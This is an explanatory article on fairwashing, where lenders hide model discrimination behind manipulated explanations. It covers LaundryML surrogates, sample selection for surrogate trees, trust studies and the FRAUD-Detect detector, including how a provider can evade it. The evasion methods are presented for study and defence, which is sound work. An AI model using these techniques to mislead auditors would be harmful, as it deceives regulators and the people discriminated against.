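# Fairwashing and the manipulation of explanations to conceal discrimination

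## How explanations are used to check a model for discrimination

Fairwashing means giving the false impression that a machine-learning model is fair. It usually works through the explanations that companies give customers, courts and regulators, which are short accounts of why a model reached a decision. These explanations can help outsiders discover that a model treats women or Black applicants worse. A company that wants to hide such discrimination can supply explanations that make the model look fair without changing its decisions.

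Explanations of AI models are already widely used in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of those using AI applied some method of explaining it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, says that supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities. It gives avoiding discriminatory decisions as one reason. Through the BIS's *Project Noor*, authorities in Hong Kong and Britain are building a prototype that supervisors could use to examine banks' models themselves, including for fairness.

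### A lender and an auditor

Take a lender that uses a model to decide on personal loans. Of 100 men who apply, the model approves 60. Of 100 women, it approves 40. The approval rates are 0.60 and 0.40, and the difference between them, 0.20, is the parity gap. In symbols:

|P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)|

Here ŷ = 1 means a favourable decision, and s is the sensitive attribute, a feature such as gender or race on which decisions should not depend. In this case, s is 1 for men and 0 for women. If the gap is zero, the model satisfies demographic parity.

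It is easy to read too much into the parity gap. Suppose that exactly 60 of the men and 40 of the women would have repaid, and that the model approved exactly those people. The parity gap is still 0.20, even though every creditworthy applicant got a loan. Another measure, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among the people who would have repaid, and the lender's gap on that measure is zero. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) also warn about comparisons of approval rates in general, because a low rate may reflect creditworthiness rather than discrimination. Much of the research on fairwashing still uses the parity gap because it requires only the decisions and each person's group.

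The auditor is whoever checks the model, whether a regulator, an outside firm, a court's expert, or the applicants themselves. The model is usually a black box to the auditor, who can query it (submit an applicant's details and receive a decision) but cannot inspect its code or learned parameters. The lender is the provider, the company that owns and runs the model and has an interest in passing the audit.

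An auditor who had many real applications and knew every applicant's gender could compute the parity gap without an explanation, but auditors often lack one or the other. US law bars lenders from collecting applicants' protected characteristics, so the lending platform that Coots and colleagues studied had to guess gender from first names. A refused applicant may know of only one decision, which is not enough to calculate a gap. Even a well-measured gap does not show whether gender or a legitimate difference in finances caused it, and an explanation looks most useful for answering that question.

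An explanation is harder to trust when the party supplying it wants to defend the model's decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. When developers debug their own model, everybody involved wants the explanation to be right. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant wants grounds to contest the refusal, but the bank, which supplies the explanation, wants the refusal to stand.

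### Why deleting gender does not settle the matter

The lender's model could discriminate by gender even if it never receives gender as an input, because other features, called proxies, can stand in for gender. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) gives the standard example of zip codes, which serve as a proxy for race in redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit to neighbourhoods because of who lives there.

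No single feature has to be a strong proxy for a sensitive attribute, since a model can combine many weak ones. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by training a classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from all the other features. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The classifier reached 0.69 for race in the criminal-justice dataset COMPAS, 0.79 for age in the loan dataset German Credit, and 0.93 for gender in the census dataset Adult Income. Deleting the gender column from Adult Income therefore removes rather little of the information about gender.

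Coots and colleagues found a similar problem at a working lender. They examined 79,251 loans from a US online platform whose model excludes gender and race. The annualised return was 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, which suggests that women were paying more than their risk warranted. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same features, and the substitute overestimated women's risk. It also underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, so leaving out an attribute does not always disadvantage the group one would expect. Adding gender and race to the model corrected both errors, though US fair-lending law forbids lenders from doing this. *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022) reports a similar result from a simulation, in which legal regimes that banned the use of gender data had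 significantly more discrimination.

If a lending model doesn't use gender as an input, an accurate explanation of it will give gender no role. An auditor can conclude from this only that the lender left gender out of the inputs, not that the model doesn't discriminate by gender.

### The kinds of explanation

The explanations at issue are post hoc, meaning a separate method produces them after the model is trained. They come in several forms, and a provider can manipulate any of them.

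A **global surrogate** is a simple, readable model that imitates the black box across a whole population. It might be a decision tree or a rule list, a series of if-then rules read from the top until one applies ("if the applicant has defaulted before, refuse; otherwise, if income exceeds 40,000, approve"). The auditor studies the surrogate in place of the black box and relies on it because of its fidelity, the share of cases in which the two give the same answer. A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.90 disagrees with the black box on one applicant in ten, but the figure doesn't show which applicants these are, and they could all be women.

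A **local attribution** explains one decision by giving each feature a number for its contribution. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce an insurance example in which a customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Location can act as a proxy for race, even though the explanation seems clear and harmless. To judge a whole model, an auditor can add up the absolute sizes of each feature's attributions over many people, as *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes. The auditor can then check whether gender ranks near the top.

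A **counterfactual** describes a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, a loan applicant might be told that they would have been approved if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. The method searches for an imaginary applicant who resembles the real one but gets the other answer. Bordt and colleagues note that it may look for the closest such applicant or accept one that is close enough, and there are usually several candidates. If changing the applicant's gender would also have reversed the refusal, the lender can truthfully cite income and leave out gender.

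For models that read text, such as a program that screens job applications, the explanation is often a set of **highlighted words**. Each word is a feature, and its shading shows its attribution. A recruiter might see "managed" and "budget" shaded dark and "women's chess club" unshaded, and conclude that gender did not affect the decision.

### How LIME and SHAP compute an attribution

The two main methods in experiments on fairwashing are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). In the Bank of England survey, 64% of the firms using AI reported using Shapley-based explanations. LIME and Kernel SHAP, the common version of SHAP, need only the black box's outputs, so an auditor who can query the model can run them.

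Both start from one applicant and generate many altered copies, or perturbations: the same person with a different income, a different age, a different postcode. They query the black box on each copy and fit a simple linear model to the answers. The coefficients of that linear model are the attributions. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the two methods as a single problem, which is to find the g that minimises

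Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² · π_x(x′) + Ω(g), with the sum running over all x′ in X′

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the applicant whose decision needs explaining, x′ is one altered copy, and X′ is the set of all the copies.
- f is the black box and g is the linear model, so the square bracket holds the error that g makes on one copy.
- π_x(x′) is the weight of that copy, which measures how close it is to x.
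- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which keeps the explanation short enough to read.

Suppose g's output differs from the black box's by 0.2 on two copies, a near one with weight 0.9 and a distant one with weight 0.1. The near copy adds 0.036 to the sum and the distant one adds 0.004. The fit therefore prioritises accuracy near the applicant, even if g becomes less accurate elsewhere.

LIME sets the weights by an ordinary measure of distance and the penalty by the number of features g uses. Slack and colleagues generated their LIME copies by adding random noise to every feature. Kernel SHAP instead treats some of the applicant's features as absent and fills them in from a background sample of other people. Its weights depend on how many features the copy keeps, so "closeness" describes them more loosely. These weights make the coefficients equal Shapley values, which come from a game theory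 rule for dividing a payoff among players.

Suppose, for example, that the model's average approval score over the background sample is 0.50. Fixing the applicant's income raises the average to 0.60, fixing her gender alone lowers it to 0.30, and fixing both gives 0.30, which is her score. Income adds 0.10 if it is fixed first and nothing if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.05. Gender subtracts 0.20 if it is fixed first and 0.30 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is −0.25. The two values sum to −0.20, the difference between her score and the model's average.

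The objective uses only the black box's outputs on altered copies, many of which describe people who do not exist. The 0.50 in the example depends on who is in the background sample. Anyone who controls the model's outputs on artificial inputs, or who picks the sample, can therefore influence the attribution.

### What fairwashing means and where a provider can intervene

The term "fairwashing" comes from Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), who define it in *Fairwashing* as "promoting the false perception that the learning models used by the company are fair" when they might not be. In their scenario, a company that fears an audit looks for a surrogate model that agrees with its own most of the time but has a much smaller parity gap, and shows the surrogate to the auditor. The audience might also be a single complainant or a suing group, their term for the people who contest their decisions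 and for whom the company must produce one consistent explanation. They thought the law left room for this because it required explanations without specifying what made one valid.

Later work has widened the term "fairwashing" to cover other tampering with the evidence. Baniecki and Biecek sort attacks on explanations by whether the attacker changes the data, the model or both, and their list of common attacks also includes changing the explanation itself. In an audit, manipulation can also occur through the choice of explanation method or after the auditor has left.

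| What the provider changes | What the lender does | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | Presents a surrogate that is fairer than the model | Readable rules with a small parity gap |
| The model | Builds or retrains it so that explainers give gender little weight | Biased decisions with innocent attributions |
| The data behind the explanation | Picks the people in the sample that the explainer uses | A correct calculation in which gender matters less |
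| The method | Tries several explainers and reports the most flattering | A genuine result from a respected method |
| The model in use | Passes the audit with a fair model, then runs another | An accurate report on a model that no longer decides anything |

Only some of these involve a false statement. Bordt and colleagues mainly emphasize the provider's freedom to choose, since several defensible explanations usually exist for the same decision and there is no agreed way to tell which is true. Swapping a model is also sometimes hard to distinguish from maintaining it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that regulators' rules on model changes leave it unclear what counts as a change when a model updates itself on new data.

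Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, object to treating fairwashing as an attack and call it a structural risk of every post hoc explanation. They have a point, since an honest lender with an unreliable explainer can also mislead an auditor. But a dishonest lender can make sure that all the errors fall in its favour, which would not necessarily happen with an honest one.

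### The datasets behind the experiments

Most experiments on fairwashing use at least one of three public datasets. COMPAS contains records that the news organisation ProPublica collected on some 6,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and is named after a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. Adult Income covers 32,561 people from the 1994 US census and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit labels 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks.

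Researchers train their own models on these old benchmarks instead of testing deployed systems, and they sometimes make the models unfair on purpose. Slack and colleagues, for example, built classifiers for COMPAS that used only race. Adult Income has 14 attributes, while online lenders' models often use thousands, according to Coots and colleagues. The experiments are good evidence that a given trick can work, but much weaker evidence of how often it would work on a real lender's model or whether any lender has tried it. Results on the same dataset are not always comparable. With COMPAS, Aïvodji and colleagues predicted whether a person would reoffend within two years, while Slack and colleagues used a label of high or low risk. With German Credit, Slack and colleagues treated gender as the sensitive attribute, while Ceccon and colleagues used age.

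## Explaining an unfair model with a fairer surrogate

The most direct way to fairwash a model is to leave it unchanged and explain it with a fairer surrogate. The lender in the earlier example approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a parity gap of 0.20. Suppose the lender shows the auditor a surrogate that agrees with the real model on 180 of these 200 applicants. On the other 20, the surrogate refuses 10 men whom the model approved and approves 10 women whom the model refused, so it approves 50 men and 50 women. The surrogate has a fidelity of 180/200, or 0.90, and no parity gap, but the real model still refuses those 10 women. Aïvodji and colleagues call the search for such a surrogate **rationalisation**.

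### How LaundryML finds the surrogate

A readable surrogate can't list 20 applicants by name. It has to consist of a few general rules that happen to shift the right number of answers. LaundryML, the algorithm that Aïvodji and colleagues built, searches for such rules in four steps:

1. The provider runs the black box on everyone in the suing group and records its answers. The surrogate will learn to predict these answers, whether or not they were correct.
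2. The algorithm finds the rule list with the lowest score on an objective that penalises disagreement, unfairness and length.
3. It then forbids one of the conditions in that list, such as "is married", and searches again. By repeating this with different conditions, it collects a whole series of good rule lists.
4. The provider looks through the series and picks a list that is both faithful and fair-looking.

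The objective in the second step is

(1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λ · K

The error is the share of the suing group on which the rule list disagrees with the black box, so it equals one minus the fidelity. The unfairness is the rule list's own parity gap, and K is its number of rules. The provider sets β, between 0 and 1, to decide how much a small gap matters compared with fidelity. The other setting, λ, is the penalty for each additional rule.

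Suppose two candidate lists for the 200 applicants have three rules each, and λ is 0.005. The first has a fidelity of 0.96 and keeps the gap of 0.20, while the second has a fidelity of 0.90 and no gap. With β at 0.1, the first list scores 0.071 and the second 0.105, so the search selects the first, which is more faithful. With β at 0.5, the scores are 0.135 and 0.065, so the search selects the second, which hides the discrimination.

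LaundryML finds the best list with a modified version of CORELS, an algorithm that can rule out most possible lists without checking each one. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of a list produced by CORELS. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An auditor can read such a list in seconds, but would see no sign in it if the rules had been chosen to make a model look fair.

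### What LaundryML achieved in 2019

Aïvodji and colleagues tried LaundryML on Adult Income and on ProPublica's recidivism data. For each dataset, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, as the black box and set aside part of the data as the suing group. They then ran the search with 12 combinations of β and λ, collecting 50 rule lists each time. They discarded every list with more than half the black box's gap and kept the most faithful of the rest.

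| | Adult Income | ProPublica recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| Black box's parity gap | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Surrogate's parity gap | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Surrogate's fidelity | 0.908 | 0.748 |
| Importance of the sensitive attribute in the black box | Gender ranked 2nd | Race ranked 5th |
| Importance of the sensitive attribute in the surrogate | Gender ranked last | Race ranked 13th |

The importance rankings come from FairML, an auditing tool that estimates how much each feature affects a model's answers. An auditor who ran FairML on the Adult surrogate would conclude that gender hardly mattered. FairML ranked gender second for the black box itself, so the deception depends on the auditor examining only the surrogate.

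The Adult result is much more convincing than the result for defendants. With a fidelity of 0.748, the surrogate for defendants disagrees with the black box in about one case in four, and an auditor with any minimum standard for fidelity would probably reject it. The researchers also repeated the Adult experiment with three other types of black box and three other fairness measures, and found usable surrogates every time.

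### Explaining a single refusal

A provider may have to explain a decision to only one person, such as a woman who complains about her own refusal. For this case LaundryML has a local version, which the paper calls outcome rationalisation. It builds rule lists from the black box's decisions on the people most similar to her, who make up 10% of the suing group. From the lists that also refuse her, the provider picks the one with the smallest parity gap among these neighbours. Fidelity here means only that the surrogate makes the same decision about her as the black box.

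Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on 2,634 women from Adult Income and 285 Black defendants from the ProPublica data, all of whom had received the unfavourable answer and had a parity gap above 0.05 among their neighbours. With β at 0.9, the search found a surrogate for every woman that gave her the same unfavourable answer and had no parity gap. For every defendant, it found a surrogate with at most half the black box's gap.

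This test is much easier to pass than the global one, though its results sound stronger. A surrogate that refused everyone in the neighbourhood would agree with the woman's refusal and have a gap of zero, since it would refuse men and women alike. With β at 0.9, it would also score well on the objective. If the black box approved 20% of the neighbours, refusing them all would add only 0.02 to the score. This may be why the share of women with at least one agreeing surrogate rose from 92.9% to 100% as β increased from 0.1 to 0.9. An auditor could expose such a surrogate by checking how often it agrees with the black box about the neighbours.

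### How much fidelity it costs to hide a gap

The global version has no such shortcut, because the surrogate must match the black box across the whole suing group. Removing a gap then always reduces fidelity, and the minimum reduction can be calculated.

Let Δ be the black box's parity gap and p the smaller group's share of the population. Suppose the surrogate changes a fraction a of the answers in the smaller group and a fraction b in the larger group. Changing a fraction a of a group's answers can move its approval rate by at most a, so closing the gap requires

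a + b ≥ Δ

The surrogate's total disagreement with the black box is

p · a + (1 − p) · b

Closing one percentage point of the gap costs p points of fidelity if the surrogate changes answers in the smaller group and 1 − p points if it changes them in the larger group. Since p is at most one half, the cheapest plan is to change only the smaller group's answers. This gives

minimum loss of fidelity = p · Δ

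Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove a matching theorem in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a predictor has no parity gap, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates. Replacing the true outcomes with the black box's answers gives the inequality above. Zhao and Gordon also note that a predictor's overall error can stay small even if it makes many errors about a minority.

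For the lender's gap of 0.20, the formula gives these figures:

| Smaller group's share | Changed answers per 1,000 applicants | Overall fidelity | Fidelity within the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.998 | 0.80 |

The discrimination against each member of the smaller group is the same in every row, but hiding it lowers the surrogate's overall fidelity less as the group shrinks. In the second row, the lender refuses 60 of 100 minority applicants. The surrogate wrongly shows 20 of those 60 as approved, yet its overall fidelity is 0.98. One possible check, based on the last column, is to compare fidelity between groups, as a method called FRAUD-Detect does.

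The formula also implies that fairwashing was not the main reason for the surrogates' errors in 2019. On Adult Income, LaundryML reduced the gap by 0.072. Since the smaller group is at most half the population, this required the surrogate to disagree with the black box on at most 0.036 of the suing group, but it disagreed on 0.092. The rest of the disagreement most likely arose because a few rules cannot reproduce a random forest.

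An honest surrogate with a fidelity of 0.90 would disagree with the lender's model on 20 of the 200 applicants, and those errors would fall arbitrarily on men and women. A dishonest provider can look for a surrogate with the same fidelity whose 20 errors all reduce the gap between men and women. The auditor can't tell from the fidelity which surrogate the provider has supplied.

A provider may not even need a special algorithm if the auditor limits the length of the explanation. In *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) imagine a bank that lends to elves only if they earn more than 10 coins, and never to ogres. The regulator requires a surrogate decision tree, limits its depth to keep it readable, and lets the bank choose the sample of customers used to train it. The standard training method starts the tree with the question that best separates approvals from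 refusals in that sample.

In their example, the sample has six elves and four ogres, and half of each group earns more than 10 coins. The bank approves three elves. The training method scores each question by how mixed the resulting groups are, and lower is better. Salary scores 0.24 and species scores 0.30, so salary becomes the tree's first question. If the regulator allowed only one question, the tree would approve everyone with a high salary, including two ogres whom the bank refused. It would approve half the elves and half the ogres, which would hide the bank's real gap of 0.50. Its error rate would be two in ten, exactly the minimum p · Δ (0.4 × 0.5).

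Wilhelm and Zweig prove that the bank can push the question about species as far down the tree as it likes by choosing the sample, even though no ogre ever gets a loan. They had expected such extreme discrimination to show up in one of the tree's first questions.

### New complainants and updated models

The 2019 experiments suggested that a fairwashed explanation might start to fail if more people joined the complaint, because the surrogates were slightly less faithful on people outside the suing group. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), using four datasets, four types of black box, three types of surrogate and four fairness measures, including the parity gap and equal opportunity.

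They also set a limit on unfairness and looked for the most faithful surrogate within it, instead of using β to balance fidelity against unfairness. Repeating this for 300 limits gave them a curve of the best fidelity at each level of unfairness, which they call the fidelity–unfairness trade-off. One search took about five minutes on an ordinary processor.

The table gives their results for surrogates based on logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. Every surrogate was less than half as unfair as its black box. The fidelity figures apply to every black box and every fairness measure.

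| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Black boxes' parity gaps | Surrogates' fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Income above $50,000 | Women and men | 0.16–0.17 | Above 92% |
| Bank Marketing (Portugal) | Customer will open a term deposit | Ages 30–60 and all others | 0.09–0.10 | Above 96% |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | Black and white defendants | 0.24–0.28 | Above 81% |
| Default Credit (Taiwan) | Default on a credit card | Women and men | 0.02–0.03 | Above 90% |

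Some of these figures are more alarming than others. The Default Credit models had hardly any parity gap to hide. COMPAS had the largest gap, and halving it lowered the surrogate's fidelity by more than a tenth compared with an honest logistic regression. In most other cases the loss was tiny. This fits the formula, in which the minimum loss of fidelity rises with the size of the gap. Fairwashing with a surrogate is therefore easier when discrimination is moderate than when it is blatant, unless the group concerned is small.

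The researchers also measured the surrogates' fidelity and unfairness on people whose data had not been used to build either the black box or the surrogate. The trade-off was about the same as in the suing group. An auditor could therefore catch only a minority of fairwashed surrogates by bringing in a second group of complainants and checking whether fidelity drops. A provider could also justify later decisions with a surrogate it had built for one lawsuit.

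Companies often update their models, so an old explanation might not match the new model. Aïvodji and colleagues simulated this by building a surrogate for one black box and testing it on the other three. In one case on Adult Income, a surrogate built for a neural network had a fidelity of 95% to that network and 94%, 95% and 93% to the other three models. These similar figures are not very surprising, because the four models gave the same answer for about 95% of people. Some surrogates exceeded the limit on unfairness or lost fidelity when tested on another model. But transfer worked often enough that an auditor can't rely on an update to expose a fairwashed surrogate.

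This is possible because a black box has many surrogates that are about equally faithful but differ in fairness, as Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. Researchers call a collection of similarly good models a Rashomon set.

### Hiding the reasons for a decision

LaundryML changes some of the black box's answers to reduce the gap. A provider can also keep all the answers and change only the reasons given for them. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead people this way.

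Their proof uses a simple case with two features that always have the same value. People consider one feature an acceptable basis for decisions and the other unacceptable. The black box approves anyone whose unacceptable feature is zero or more, and the surrogate applies the same threshold to the acceptable feature. The two models always make the same decisions, but the surrogate doesn't include the feature that the black box uses.

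Real features are rarely perfect copies of one another, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also give a more general condition. A misleading surrogate exists if a model without the forbidden features can closely reproduce the black box's answers and a readable explanation can closely reproduce that model. This requires the remaining features to together contain most of the relevant information about race or gender, which is common, as the earlier discussion of proxies showed.

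This trick leaves the parity gap in place, because a surrogate that gives the same answers as the black box must have the same gap. An auditor who knows everyone's group could calculate the gap from the surrogate. But the auditor loses the evidence of what caused it, which was the main reason for wanting an explanation.

The same problem can lead to false accusations of discrimination. Rudin argues that this may have happened with COMPAS. ProPublica approximated the COMPAS score with a linear model that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS is probably not linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with those two features. High fidelity shows that a surrogate predicts a model's outputs well, but it is not evidence of how the model produces them, whether the surrogate is used to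 accuse the model or defend it.

### How misleading surrogates change trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations persuade people. They asked 47 law students familiar with bail decisions which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should or should not use. The students most wanted the model to exclude race and gender, and to consider prior jail time and past failures to appear in court.

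The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts that the students wanted. They wrote three explanations of it with almost the same fidelity, so that differences in accuracy would not affect the result. They showed each of 41 students either the real model or one of the explanations, and asked if they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

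| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The real model | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two desired facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with only the two desired facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the most misleading explanation as after seeing the model itself. Yet the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. When giving their reasons, the students mostly mentioned whether race and gender appeared.

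With only about ten students in each group, the ratio of 9.8 is very imprecise. The 9.1% is probably one student out of eleven, and a second would have halved the ratio. The contrast between roughly 10% and 70% or more is too large to dismiss for that reason. The study therefore gives good evidence that leaving out race and gender increases trust, but weaker evidence that adding the desired facts increases it further.

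An explanation can also raise trust without misdescribing the model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) describes a study of a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. The researchers showed 83 people its predictions for eight candidates. Some participants saw little more than the candidate's profile and the prediction. Others also saw accurate but irrelevant material, including the model's overall accuracy, charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The people with the most material agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also trusted it more than those with the least material, and fewer of them noticed a problem with race or gender, though no participant worked out the rule.

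Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people question the model instead of giving them one fixed explanation. When they let six more students explore different explanations of the bail model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it. This is encouraging, but six people are too few to settle whether the approach works, and the provider neither controlled nor manipulated the tool they used.

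Even an honest explanation may not help if the model discriminates through a proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to judge loan applications with the help of a biased model. For some participants the model used gender, and for others it used the applicant's university, with women's colleges counting against the applicant. Explanations helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. In both cases, people who saw explanations approved fewer women than people who saw only the model's predictions. The researchers then told participants in the university group that the model was biased. Those who had explanations became more likely to call it unfair and approved more women. Among those without explanations, the warning made no significant difference.

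## Whether a fairwashed surrogate can be detected

The pattern of a surrogate's errors might show whether it is fairwashed, though its overall fidelity doesn't. Aïvodji and colleagues suggested in 2021 that fairwashed surrogates could have low fidelity on particular subgroups. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduced FRAUD-Detect, the first detector based on this idea. FRAUD-Detect responds to severe fairwashing on some datasets, but it has trouble telling a fairwashed surrogate from one that unintentionally fits two groups unequally.

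### Why an honest surrogate also understates the gap

A surrogate can refuse people whom the black box approved, or approve people whom it refused. Two rates describe how often this happens:

- The true-positive rate, T, is the share of the people approved by the black box whom the surrogate also approves.
- The false-positive rate, F, is the share of the people refused by the black box whom the surrogate approves.

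Both rates measure agreement with the black box, so a "true" positive may still be a bad decision.

Suppose the black box approves a share m of men and a share w of women, which makes its parity gap Δ = m − w. If an honest surrogate has the same T and F for both groups, it approves these shares:

men: m · T + (1 − m) · F

women: w · T + (1 − w) · F

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

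surrogate's gap = (T − F) · Δ

The surrogate therefore hides Δ · (1 − T + F) of the real gap, even though nobody intended it to.

For the lender with 200 applicants and a gap of 0.20, if T is 0.9 and F is 0.1, the surrogate approves 54 of the 60 men the model approved and 4 of the 40 it refused, or 58 in total. It approves 36 of the 40 approved women and 6 of the 60 refused women, or 42 in total, so its gap is 0.16. The gap shrinks because the model approved more men than women, so the surrogate's errors turn more men's approvals into refusals and more women's refusals into approvals.

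Shamsabadi and colleagues call the hidden part, 0.04 in this case, irreducible, and conclude that fairwashing cannot be completely eliminated if the black box has a parity gap. This is a little too strong, because the hidden part disappears if the surrogate has perfect fidelity, as they acknowledge. A surrogate whose error rates differ between groups can also show a larger gap than the black box. Their theorem excludes that case by assumption, because a provider would have no reason to present such a surrogate. Still, the result means that an auditor should expect even an honest provider's surrogate to understate the gap somewhat. In their experiments, honest surrogates usually looked fairer than the black box.

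### How FRAUD-Detect works

The honest surrogate above has a fidelity of 0.90, the same as the dishonest surrogate with no gap in the earlier example. Comparing fidelity for men and women doesn't distinguish the two surrogates either, since each makes ten errors about men and ten about women. The difference appears only when the auditor also separates approvals from refusals, because the dishonest surrogate's errors are all refusals for men and all approvals for women.

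FRAUD-Detect makes this comparison in four steps:

1. The auditor collects the suing group's data, including each person's gender and the decision they received from the black box.
2. The auditor queries the surrogate about the same people.
3. For each gender, the auditor calculates T, F and their complements, 1 − T and 1 − F. These four rates form a confusion matrix.
4. The auditor measures how much the two matrices differ and flags the surrogate if the result exceeds a threshold.

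The auditor doesn't need to query the black box, because the complainants already know its decisions about them. The measure in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where the pᵢ are the four rates for men and the qᵢ are the four rates for women. It is zero when the two matrices are identical.

The table applies this formula to five possible surrogates for the lender. In the middle columns, the first number is for men and the second is for women.

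| Surrogate's errors | Wrongly refused | Wrongly approved | Fidelity | Surrogate's gap | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates for both groups | 6 / 4 | 4 / 6 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0 |
| All close the gap | 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 0.90 | 0 | Infinite |
| Most close the gap | 12 / 2 | 2 / 12 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Many errors in both directions | 18 / 8 | 8 / 18 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Most widen the gap | 3 / 8 | 8 / 3 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

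In the second row, the surrogate never wrongly refuses a woman, so the formula divides by zero. The researchers ran into the same problem in some of their most heavily fairwashed cases. In the third row, T is 0.80 for men and 0.95 for women, while F is 0.05 for men and 0.20 for women. The divergence is

0.80 · ln(0.80/0.95) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.20 · ln(0.20/0.05) ≈ 0.23

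The surrogate in the last row exaggerates the discrimination but has the same divergence as one that hides it, so an auditor shouldn't look at the divergence alone.

### Results on three datasets

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the detector on COMPAS, Adult Income and Bank Marketing. They used four types of black box (AdaBoost, gradient-boosted trees, random forests and neural networks) and two types of surrogate (logistic regression and decision trees). For each of ten random splits of the data, they trained the black box on 67% of the people and used another 16.5% as the suing group.

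The divergence generally rose as the researchers made the surrogates look fairer. When decision trees explained a random forest on COMPAS, halving the surrogate's gap quadrupled the divergence. This effect was much weaker on other data. The next table gives the range of average divergences across the eight combinations of black box and surrogate, at two levels that they label 5% and 50% fairwashing.

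| Dataset | Black boxes' parity gaps | Divergence at 5% fairwashing | Divergence at 50% fairwashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.21–0.27 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Adult Income | 0.12–0.17 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.15–0.21 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.07–0.10 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.03–0.06 |

On Bank Marketing, the detector can hardly distinguish light from heavy fairwashing. This makes sense, because hiding a small gap requires changing few answers. No single threshold would work for all three datasets. A threshold of 0.1 would flag the average lightly fairwashed surrogate on Adult Income but miss the average heavily fairwashed one on Bank Marketing.

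### A provider who knows about the detector

A dishonest provider could itself calculate the divergence before handing over a surrogate. To simulate this, the researchers searched for the logistic regression with the smallest parity gap among those whose errors and divergence stayed below set limits. They tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2.

On COMPAS, Shamsabadi and colleagues' AdaBoost model had a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the provider could still find a surrogate with no gap, but with a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could achieve was 0.107. They take this as evidence that the detector is robust, since avoiding detection forces the provider to reveal some of the discrimination.

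These results also give reason for less optimism, because even the stricter threshold let the provider hide half the gap. On COMPAS, surrogates with only 5% fairwashing had average divergences of 0.10 or more, so a threshold strict enough to constrain a dishonest provider would also flag many surrogates that hide very little. On Adult Income, the search failed to find the smallest possible gap, so a more capable provider might reduce the gap further than the experiment suggests.

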